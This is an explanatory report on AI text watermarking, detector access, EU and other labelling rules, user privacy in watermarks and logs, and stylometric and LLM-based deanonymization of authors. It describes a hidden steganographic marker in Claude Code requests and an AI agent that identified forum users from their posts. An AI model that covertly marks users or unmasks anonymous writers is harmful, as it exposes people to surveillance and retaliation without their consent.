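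This exception could cover most machine-written articles in well-run newspapers. It makes sense if the purpose of a label is to warn readers that nobody has checked the facts. But readers who want to know whether a person wrote an article won't find out. An outlet that checked an article by one of the Iranian campaign's invented journalists could have published it without a label, even though the byline was false.

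The exception is also hard to enforce. Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that publishers who follow the Code must have a policy that names the responsible person and describes how they organise and staff the review. They do not have to record each review, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A regulator investigating an unlabelled article may therefore find a good policy but no evidence that anybody followed it. A publisher that keeps a short note of who checked what could defend itself more easily.

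### One watermark, above 200 tokens

The Code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata, because no single technique is good enough. Free-form text, such as the words in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. This exception doesn't mean that text watermarks are unusually dependable. When someone copies a paragraph out of a file that has both marks, the copy keeps only the watermark.

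Providers may also log their output, but logging cannot replace the watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues limit logging to the output and want users to control what the provider records and how long it keeps it. They state that the Code creates no general commitment to store prompts.

The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking but requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Freshfields reads the Code as exempting everything below 200 tokens, whereas Gleiss Lutz says shorter text still needs a watermark, though it may be less reliable. The Code's wording fits Freshfields' reading better, because the passage about lower reliability concerns text above 200 tokens.

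The threshold sets the length at which a company must watermark a text, but a test may well fail to find the watermark in a text of that length. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, the test missed 61% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens, and many social media posts are shorter than that. If a propagandist asks for 50 posts at once, the whole answer is long enough to need a watermark, but each post may be too short to test once posted separately.

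### Who gets to use the detectors

A mark that nobody can look for does not satisfy Article 50(2). Signatories must therefore offer a way to detect their marks, which can be a public specification, a program to download or an online service. It must be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the service is expensive to run. The following always get free access with no limit on volume:

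- regulators and law enforcement authorities
- media organisations and fact-checkers
- trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority from online platforms
- independent researchers, and educational and research institutions
- civil society organisations

If the general public may see a system's output, the public should normally be able to use the detector too. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for detectors of watermarks in free-form text, because the results may be misleading or uncertain. A provider may restrict such a detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, and must give access to the groups listed above, subject to security checks. The restriction should end once more reliable methods are established.

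Caution is reasonable because someone who doesn't know about base rates could easily treat a weak result as proof, and unlimited testing may also make a watermark easier to attack. But in misconduct cases, a university can qualify for access while the student it accuses probably can't. The Code partly remedies this by requiring the provider to supply, on request, a signed copy of the result with the time of the test and a hash, a short code computed from the submitted text. The student could compute the hash again to confirm that the university had tested the essay they handed in, but they still couldn't run the test on their own earlier drafts.

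Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview, and organisations can apply for access through a form. The eligible groups it names closely match the Code's list, except that it doesn't mention trusted flaggers, though it may still accept them. The company's tool for checking signed metadata in files is open to everyone, as it should be under the Code, whose exception covers only text watermarks.

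As described, the preview is consistent with the Code. Whether it is consistent in practice depends on how many eligible applicants get access and how long they wait. A local newspaper that waited three months for an answer, for example, would not have the access that the Code provides for. Anthropic has not published figures on admissions or waiting times.

The Code also protects the people who submit text. Signatories must delete it as soon as the test is over and may not keep a verbatim copy, though they may briefly retain limited data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. The Code encourages them to let people upload, where possible, something derived from the text that doesn't reveal its meaning.

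Post-hoc detectors have only a supporting role. Bontcheva and colleagues call them forensic detection and make them optional, on the grounds that in June 2026 they were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. This judgement is surprising for ordinary English prose, on which the best commercial detectors have done considerably better than SynthID-Text in published tests. But post-hoc detectors are less consistent on edited text and less suited to showing that a text came from a particular provider's system, which Article 50(2) requires each provider to make possible.

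### Checking every provider at once

Today, a fact-checker with an anonymous article has to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. Freshfields lists the options:

- a standard interface that passes each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
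- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- any other solution that works comparably well

A shared search would save time, but false alarms add up when a text is tested against many keys. To keep the overall false-positive rate at about 1% across 20 detectors, each test would need a rate of 0.05%, and would therefore miss more watermarked text. A signpost would avoid this problem by identifying the one detector to use. In plain text, though, the signpost would probably have to be a watermark itself, so it would also need a reasonably long passage.

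### Code, translation and editing

The Guidelines exclude source code from Article 50(2), including comments that form an integral part of it, because the code is meant for a computer to run. The EU therefore does not require the watermarks that some programmers worried would damage their code. The Guidelines also exclude single words, image captions, messages that only other machines will process, and the intermediate reasoning steps of an AI agent. Any text the agent then produces for people to read still needs a mark.

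The exemptions for translation and standard editing apply even when a general-purpose chatbot does the translating or editing. If someone asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a letter and then to write a speech, the provider has to mark only the speech. The provider also has to mark summaries. To mark only what the law requires, the provider would need software that classifies each answer, while generating it, as either standard editing or rewriting.

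Anthropic avoids that decision by marking all text from its supported models, including translations, proofreading and the output of its programming tool, Claude Code. The Guidelines exempt such text from marking but don't forbid marking it. But a positive result then doesn't show that the law required anyone to mark the text.

The Guidelines are less clear about whether publishers have to label translations. They give a machine-assisted translation that a person has checked as an example of a text that needs no label because of human review. That example would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label. A newspaper that publishes unchecked machine translations of its political coverage would be safer labelling them.

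### Keeping the writer's identity out of the mark

Under paragraph 94 of the Guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator of content in order to mark or detect it, because the duty concerns only how the content was produced. A company therefore could not cite Article 50 to justify putting account numbers in its watermark. It might still try to justify them on other grounds, such as preventing fraud, but would then need a separate basis in data protection law. Paragraph 94 is only guidance, so a court could interpret the law differently.

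The rules for metadata allow more personal information. The Code encourages providers to record the name of the system, the company and the time, and discourages adding anything sensitive about the user. If a user asks to include personal details, the provider should preferably put them in a separate field. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, had objected that the second draft's section on metadata did not address privacy, and that people disagree about what counts as personal data there. The final text addresses privacy but does not settle that disagreement. Even an exact time, for example, might help someone with access to the provider's records find the account that requested the text.

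### China, South Korea and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, rely much more on visible labels. A service that generates text must put a notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the text, or display one beside it or in the interface. The service must also add metadata to the file, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so if someone pastes the text elsewhere without the notice, there may be nothing left to detect.

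Chinese law also requires platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata and warn readers when they find it. If the metadata is missing but there are other signs of AI use, the platform must describe the content as suspected to be machine-generated. Users who publish machine-generated content must declare it.

A Chinese user can ask for output without the visible notice. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but must then keep records of who received it for at least six months. Even someone who just wants a clean draft of a letter therefore leaves a record that the authorities could later request. The record would help to trace a critic of the government as readily as a propagandist who had removed the label, and China's real-name registration rules make it easier to link an account to a person. The EU's Guidelines, by contrast, advise providers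 not to process the creator's identity for marking at all.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also covers text. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it and indicate that the output is machine-generated. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

California's AI Transparency Act does not require anyone to mark text. Its definition of generative AI mentions text, but its duties to add disclosures and provide a free detection tool apply only to images, video and audio. The Act became operative on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Californians who use Claude get watermarked text anyway, because Anthropic chose to apply its watermark worldwide.

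### Enforcement

In the EU, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. National market surveillance authorities supervise most others. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to an authority.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. Signing and following the Code can reduce the fine.

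No fine under Article 50 for unmarked or unlabelled text was publicly known by 5 December 2026, though the duty to mark the output of older systems had applied for only three days. China's internet regulator has had longer to enforce its labelling rules. Its periodic campaigns against online content, in which platforms delete posts and close accounts, have targeted missing labels among other things.

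European regulators will also have to decide how good a watermark must be. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that there are no widely accepted benchmarks, so providers will at first rely largely on their own tests. A regulator could check a provider's figures simply by asking a chatbot for 1,000 passages of 300 tokens, submitting them to the provider's detector along with 1,000 human texts, and counting the errors. But the Act requires only what is technically feasible, so a provider whose detector missed half the passages could argue that nobody can do much better at that length.

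Enforcing the label on published text is harder, because a regulator has to show that a model wrote the article and that nobody properly reviewed it. A detector can help with the first. For the second, the regulator would need to see the publisher's review policy and perhaps its drafts and internal messages. At a newspaper, those drafts and messages may also identify confidential sources.

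## Checking whether a watermark or a log identifies the user

Article 50 does not require a provider to identify anyone, but the technique that marks text as Claude's could also mark it as a particular customer's. Even a watermark that does not identify the user can show an investigator which company's records to request. Whether a system exposes its users depends on what information the watermark carries, how the provider assigns its keys, what records the provider stores, who can demand them, and what a detection query reveals.

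### What the mark carries

A zero-bit watermark with one key for all customers reveals the least about the user. A positive test shows only that someone probably used the provider's model. If ten million people used the model that month, any of them could have generated the text.

A multi-bit watermark can carry a number that belongs to one account. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 20 bits can distinguish 1,048,576 (2²⁰) accounts, and 33 bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a different number.

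In a simple design, the key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each token and determines which of the 20 bits to write there. The software favours one half if that bit is 0 and the other half if it is 1. The tester uses the key to sort the tokens by bit and takes a majority vote for each bit. In a 400-token text, each bit gets about 20 tokens. If 80% of the tokens fall in the favoured half, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main green-list experiment, the tester reads all 20 bits correctly about 97% of the time. That rate drops to about 6% if only 62.5% of the tokens fall in the favoured half.

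A single wrong bit produces a different account number. If every number belongs to a customer, the result points to an innocent person, and the mistake is undetectable from the number alone. Redundancy reduces this risk. If a provider spread a million accounts over 40-bit numbers, a random wrong number would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to a customer.

The kind of watermark that Gemini and Claude use could also carry a message. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) builds a multi-bit scheme on tournament-style sampling and reports no loss of text quality. *SAEMark* (2025) describes how to encode a user identifier by choosing among a model's finished answers, without access to the model's probabilities. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model could therefore add a mark that identifies the user, even if the developer adds none.

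*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the message a watermark carries, and warns against treating a detected watermark as the only evidence in a high-stakes case. Encryption stops outsiders from reading an account number in the message, but the provider can still read it. Replacing a name with a random number protects the user only from people who can't see the table that links the two.

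### How the provider assigns its keys

A provider can identify customers with a zero-bit watermark, which carries no message, by giving each customer a separate key. To trace a text, the provider tests every key on its list to see which customer's key fits.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) shows that keys can clearly separate sources, in this case datasets instead of customers. The researchers watermarked two datasets with different keys and trained a model on both. The matching keys gave p-values of 3.2 × 10⁻¹²⁹ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵, while the wrong keys gave values near 1.

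Testing many keys requires a much stricter threshold. With a million keys, an overall false-positive rate of 1% allows each test an error rate of only

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million. A tester who forgot this and used 1% for every key would match an unmarked text to about 10,000 customers.

Searching a million accounts instead of testing one key raises the required z-score for a green-list watermark from 2.33 to about 5.6. If 62.5% of the tokens are green, an average text reaches 2.33 at about 87 tokens and 5.6 at about 500, so the search needs less than six times as much text. A long blog post could be enough, but a short comment would not.

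Even at that threshold, one unmarked text in a hundred would match somebody's key by chance. If police checked 500 human-written letters against the whole list, they could expect about five false matches, each linked to a named customer. An investigator who already has three suspects should test only their keys, which makes a chance match with a particular innocent customer much less likely. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) found that false positives grow sharply in some schemes when there are many user identities or the text is short. It proposes using one statistic to decide whether a text has a watermark and another to identify the user.

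Providers could also assign keys by model, month, region or business. If 40 people had early access to a model with its own key, a positive test would leave only 40 possible sources. Providers should therefore say how many people share each key, not just whether it is "personal".

| Arrangement | What a match shows | Who can link it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-bit mark, one shared key | Someone probably used this provider's model | Nobody, without other records |
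| Multi-bit mark with an account number | Which account requested the text | Anyone who can read the message and look up the account |
| Separate key for each customer | Which customer's key fits | Anyone who has the list of keys and customers |
| Stored outputs | Which stored answer the text resembles | Anyone who has the log, if it records the account |

### The surveillance dispute of August 2026

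When Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, some users claimed that it secretly carried identifying information and would let the company or a government watch them. *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (Subscription Insider, 2026) reported that dozens had announced cancellations on X, though Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend.

Anthropic replied that nothing in the watermark "or its key" would let anyone recover information about a user, their organisation or their chats. Because it mentions the key, this statement rules out a separate key for every customer as well as a hidden message in the text. A denial that covered only hidden messages could still have been true of a system with separate keys.

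Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify either the charge or the denial, because they cannot see how many keys Anthropic has or who shares them. They contend that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones, and that only an independent audit could settle the matter.

That may be slightly too strong, because the crudest form of per-customer marking, a separate fixed key for each customer, would leave traces. With a fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same scores. Suppose an unmarked model, asked to name a fruit, says "apple" 40% of the time and "pear" and "plum" 30% each. A key that favours only "apple" at that point raises its share to 64% after one tournament round, while a key that favours only "pear" lowers "apple" to 28%. Two customers who each asked the same question several hundred times with identical settings could notice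 the difference. Matching answers would be evidence against a separate key for every customer, but they would not rule out a special key for a few selected people, which is what a dissident has most reason to fear.

SynthID-Text as published is zero-bit, meaning the watermark carries no message beyond its own presence, which is evidence against the users' accusation. A provider also has little motive to hide an identifier in the text, because it already has its customers' accounts and, for a time, their chats. The identifier would mainly help after the provider had deleted those chats. But users cannot confirm the denial, and an incident two months earlier had given them a reason to want to.

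### The hidden marker in Claude Code

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) mentions growing concern that companies may use hidden marks to spy on users. It cites two web articles from 2026, a SitePoint article on the "steganographic" marking of requests to Claude and Brand's *Spymarks, not watermarks*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The SitePoint article's subject matches an episode involving Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and other outlets and a developer documented that episode in detail.

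In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the developer Thereallo (2026) examined the program and found that it could alter the sentence giving the date in the instructions it sends to the model. If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also used four nearly identical apostrophes in "Today's" to indicate whether requests were going through an address on a list of Chinese companies and resellers, and whether that address contained the name of a Chinese AI laboratory.

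The date and the apostrophe together carried three bits, and the eight combinations sorted users into groups without identifying anyone. But the same set of instructions could include the user's e-mail address. The marker worked only when someone had set Claude Code to send its requests through an address other than Anthropic's. Such setups included resellers, but also companies' internal gateways and research projects.

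According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user traced the check to a version released on 2 April 2026, whose release notes did not mention it. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, called the check an experiment from March and said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. He promised to remove it in the next day's release. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, reported that Anthropic had removed the check and that Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude Code for work. Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what went wrong.

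The marker was in the requests users sent to Anthropic, not in what Claude wrote, so nobody could have used it to trace a published text. It shows that Anthropic had marked some customers' requests for months without telling them, but it is not evidence that the later watermark identifies people. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious, but wrote that hiding it made "every other privacy claim harder to believe".

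According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI had faced similar suspicions in 2025, when people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output. The company said they were a by-product of training. Users can find such characters in the text and a marker like Claude Code's in the program, but a watermark in the choice of words leaves nothing comparable to find without the key.

### What the provider stores

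A provider that saves its outputs can recognise them without a watermark. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. When somebody submits a text, the software searches the saved outputs for the one closest in meaning or wording, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

Searching a log of stored answers for similar meaning works better on reworded text than checking for a watermark does. If a model wrote "The train was late because of the snow" and someone changed it to "Snow delayed the train", most of the watermarked word sequences would be gone, but the meaning would be nearly the same. In a longer passage, the facts and their order also help identify a match. Krishna and colleagues searched 15 million stored answers and detected 80% to 97% of the texts that another model had paraphrased, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

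*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) treats a complete ledger of every prompt and response as the ideal for attribution, though an unrealistic one. A watermark is a substitute for that ledger that lets a provider recognise its model's text without keeping the text. The arguments about Claude mostly overlooked this privacy advantage. *SAEMark* similarly argues that its user marks allow attribution without storing sensitive content.

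A provider could log outputs without recording who requested them, by removing account numbers and prompts and keeping only the answers, or only a numerical summary of each answer's meaning. But many answers contain names, illnesses or details of a workplace, and even a summary can reveal much about the original. Storing only a hash of each answer would expose less, but changing a single comma in the text would prevent a match.

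A match in a log can also identify the wrong person. Suppose an employee writes a memo and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, and a colleague who receives the memo leaks it. The log will contain nearly the whole text and point to the employee, not the leaker. Two customers who ask for a standard letter may get almost the same answer, so a match could point to the wrong one.

How long the records last depends on the provider and the user's settings. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that from September 2025 Anthropic could train models on users' chats unless they opted out, whereas previously they had to opt in. Anthropic said it would generally keep chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they did not. Someone who never checked the setting could therefore have had their chats kept for much longer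 than they realised.

Another company may also have a copy of the chat, because people can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic applies the watermark there too, so a positive test would not show which of these services the writer had used, and each may have its own rules on logging. People may also read stored chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

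### Who can demand the records

A court can order a provider to keep chats it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, and affected huge numbers of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. Business customers with certain contracts were exempt.

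OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under that order ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to retain the chats it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Removing names from a chat doesn't make it anonymous if the user has described their job, town and family in it.

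Criminal investigators can ask a chatbot provider about a particular text. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts. Investigators were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The warrant required OpenAI to provide details of the account that had entered those prompts, including its other conversations. Investigators didn't need a watermark because the suspect had named the chatbot. In another case, police could learn which chatbot was used from a positive watermark test, so even a zero-bit watermark can help them identify a user.

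Such requests may be uncommon or just hard to see. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* quotes a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The number of investigations that used them is unknown, because police and parties to a lawsuit don't have to present everything they obtain. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that AI companies had reported disturbing content to the police in a handful of cases, and that many of the transcripts came from searches of users' devices. Such a search can find a conversation that is still on someone's phone even if the provider stores nothing.

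People who are not suspects can also be affected. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His question later appeared in court filings.

American courts have disagreed about whether lawyers' confidentiality rules can cover AI chats. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that the former head of a bankrupt financial company could not keep his AI chats from prosecutors, according to beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that tracks these rulings, names the case as *United States v. Heppner* and also lists a Michigan decision that protected material someone had prepared with ChatGPT for a lawsuit, on the grounds that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a person". Neither ruling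 gives ordinary AI chats the protection that a patient's conversations with a doctor have.

### What a detection query discloses

Anyone who runs a test gives the operator the text, the time and usually their own identity. This hardly matters for a published article, but with a leaked document the operator learns of the leak and usually who has a copy.

Suppose a reporter receives an anonymous document alleging fraud at a business that is an AI company's customer, and wants to know whether a chatbot invented it. If the reporter submits the document to that AI company's detector, the company could search its logs for the same text and find the source's user account. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to delete submitted text after the test, which should prevent this, but the reporter can't verify the deletion. A detector that runs on the newspaper's own computer would avoid the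 risk, as would checking the document's facts without testing its wording.

Unlike a watermark test, a log search can also reveal what other people have used the model to write. If anyone could submit a sentence and learn whether the log contained a similar one, a suspicious employer could try "I am writing to resign from my position at", followed by the company's name. A match might reveal that someone had drafted such a letter. A provider offering such searches would need to limit who can use them, require long passages and reveal nothing about the matching record.

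### Tracking dots on printed pages

Colour laser printers put identifying marks on their output long before language models did. Many cover each page with a faint pattern of tiny yellow dots, which manufacturers added to help governments trace counterfeit money. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, decoded the pattern from a Xerox printer and found that it contained the date, the time and the printer's serial number.

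Printer tracking dots work like a multi-bit watermark that carries an account number. They contain no name, but a sales record may link the printer's serial number to a buyer. The dots were meant to catch counterfeiters, but they appear on every page, including political leaflets, so they could be used for other purposes from the start. Lee Tien of the EFF warned that the technology made it "easier for governments to find dissenters".

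In the best-known case involving the dots, access logs and a publisher's attempt to verify a leaked document were enough to identify its source. In 2017 *The Intercept* published a secret American intelligence report after showing a copy to the government to check that it was authentic. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had e-mailed *The Intercept* from a work computer. Outsiders later decoded the dots in the published scans, but the affidavit did not mention them.

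Outsiders were able to decode printer dots because anyone can see them with a magnifying glass and a blue light. Reading a well-made text watermark requires its key, so if a provider added account numbers to one, the public might take much longer to find out.

### Anonymous speech and serious crime

The classic American defence of anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. She had written them on her home computer and signed some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. The US Supreme Court held the law behind the fine unconstitutional. Justice John Paul Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and wrote that it protects unpopular people from retaliation.

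If McIntyre used a chatbot to edit her leaflet today, and the chatbot's watermark contained her account number, each copy would carry a kind of signature that the state could not have required. The ruling restricts governments, so it does not stop a company from choosing to add such a mark, but a law requiring one would be open to challenge on the same grounds.

Civil-liberties groups such as the EFF accept that anonymity has limits, but they want a court to examine the evidence and give the speaker a chance to object before anyone unmasks them. A user mark would put identifying information into every text in advance, so these protections would depend on who controls the key and which country's courts have jurisdiction over them.

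Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *McIntyre*, argued that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability". People who know that nobody can trace them are more willing to lie, threaten and defraud, and their victims have no one to hold responsible. European police chiefs made a related argument about encrypted messages in 2024. They said the police could not keep the public safe, especially children, unless technology companies were able to give investigators data on suspected criminals, under lawful authority and with strong safeguards.

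Both sides accept that courts should sometimes identify a writer, but they disagree about whether companies should keep everyone's texts traceable for such cases. A watermark that identifies the user would be most useful against someone who commits a serious crime with a commercial chatbot after the provider has deleted its logs, but it would not help catch a criminal who downloads an unmarked model. Han and Hashimoto point out that more precise tracking can also make detection less effective, because people who feel watched reword their text to remove the watermark.

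The warrant for the ChatGPT user is evidence that police can trace a text to an account using ordinary records and a judge's approval. It is weaker evidence that they need companies to keep those records, because investigators had identified the suspect before the warrant from what he told their undercover agent.

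## Judging how far writing style reveals an author

An investigator may be able to identify the author of an anonymous text through stylometry, the measurement of writing style, without any records from an AI provider. Stylometry also works on text written without AI. It requires only other writing by the possible authors, and many people have posted plenty online. Language models have recently made it much easier to identify people from what they write, although much of that success comes from facts the writers disclose about themselves.

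### Counting words and learning styles

The most useful clues are habits that writers rarely notice. Function words such as "the", "of" and "if" appear in every text, and people use them at different rates. Punctuation and sentence length also vary between writers. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable. Someone's preference between them typically provides less than one bit of information about who they are. Singling out one person among 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), so an analyst has to combine many such clues. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used this approach to determine who had written the disputed essays in the *Federalist* papers, which argued for the US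 Constitution.

A common way to combine the clues is Burrows' Delta. For each common word, the tester calculates how many standard deviations a writer's rate is above or below the average for all the writers. The distance between texts A and B is

Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|,

where n is the number of words compared and zᵢ is the result for word i. Suppose an anonymous letter has z-values of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5 for three words. Ann's known writing has 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, so the differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and her distance is 0.3. Ben's has −0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, which puts him at 0.93, so the letter is closer to Ann's style. A real test would use a hundred words or more.

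Newer methods learn a style from examples. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model for each of eight authors on that author's works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the other seven. The same approach confirmed that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under L. Frank Baum's name. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines the older features with a language model, which uses these measurements of style to assess how similar two authors are.

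These measurements can also distinguish one language model's prose from another's. Desai and colleagues applied Burrows' Delta to texts by 34 models, using the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own company. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier that distinguished between code written by five models with 95.4% accuracy. Identifying models is easier than identifying people, because there are only a few dozen likely models and a tester can get as many samples from each as they want. But one model can inherit another's style. The three best chatbots in Desai and colleagues' test attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, which is consistent with the accusations of distillation.

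### Known candidates, one suspect or everyone

When investigators know that one of a few people wrote a text, they can choose the person whose style is closest to the text's. But someone is always closest, so they will choose an innocent person if the real author is missing from the list.

Verification means comparing a text with one person's known writing to judge whether that person wrote it, as a teacher might do with a student's essay. The tester has to decide how similar the texts must be to count as a match, and to do that needs to know how often texts by different people are that similar.

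In an open search, anyone might be the author, so the searcher may have no sample of the author's writing. In that case, the searcher should give no answer.

### A search among 100,000 people

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) was the first study to try stylometry on a very large population, whereas earlier work had distinguished up to about 300 authors. The researchers took three posts from a blog and compared them with the rest of that blog, mixed in with 100,000 others. The blogs had an average of 20 posts per author, according to Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* The program ranked the correct blog first about 20% of the time and in its top 20 about 35% of the time.

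When the program answered only if its confidence score was high, over 80% of its answers were right, and it still found half of the blogs it would have found by answering every time. Out of 1,000 anonymous samples, it would name about 100 authors correctly and up to 25 wrongly, and give no answer for the rest. But the right blog was always in the collection, so these figures don't cover cases such as a leaked memo whose author has never written a blog, where any name the program gave would be wrong.

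A false-match rate that sounds low can also be useless at this scale. Suppose a test wrongly matches an anonymous letter to only 0.1% of the people who didn't write it. Across 100,000 candidates, it will point to about 100 wrong people. If the author is among the candidates and the test recognises them 80% of the time, the chance that any particular match is the author is

0.8 / (0.8 + 100) ≈ 0.8%.

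If only five people could have written the letter, the same test would produce 0.004 false matches on average, and a match would be right about 99.5% of the time. But colleagues often share jargon and a house style, so the false-match rate among them may be much higher. If it were 5%, one match in five would be wrong. A style match therefore means little without other evidence that narrows the field, and its error rate has to be measured on people who write in similar circumstances.

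### Linking accounts through what people disclose

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can identify people from ordinary posts. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles openly linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web access a description of each user. The agent identified 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

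The researchers also tried the agent on interviews about AI that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to correctly identify nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain.

In a larger test, the researchers used their system to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles, while a method from before language models found 0.1%. The researchers also split the Reddit histories of 5,000 people into two parts separated by a year, and hid the later parts among 10,000 profiles. At the same precision, the system matched about a third of the 5,000 people.

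Lermen and colleagues write that their method relies mainly on the content of posts, so these results are mostly not evidence about style. In one experiment, the profiles contained only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are also not trying to hide, so the system would probably find fewer people who are. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong answers should still carry over. They calculate precision as

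π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR),

where π is the share of people who really have a second account in the collection. TPR is the share of these whom the system matches correctly, and FMR the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people with no second account whom it matches to somebody anyway. According to their estimate, the system could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had one.

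That estimate is fragile because it requires an FPIR of one in a million or less, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a second account. It must therefore depend on having seen no false matches among them. Finding none in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate only about 1.5% of the system's answers would be right. The experiments are good evidence that many people can be identified in a collection that contains them, but much weaker evidence about searches where hardly any of the people sought are in the collection.

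### Naming the author of a single text

Desai and colleagues gave chatbots only one text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from other writing in its training data. It also gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

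Success depended heavily on how much the person had published. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, and of 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but of only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there. A person who has published little is therefore fairly safe from this method, although an employer with years of their e-mails could still compare styles.

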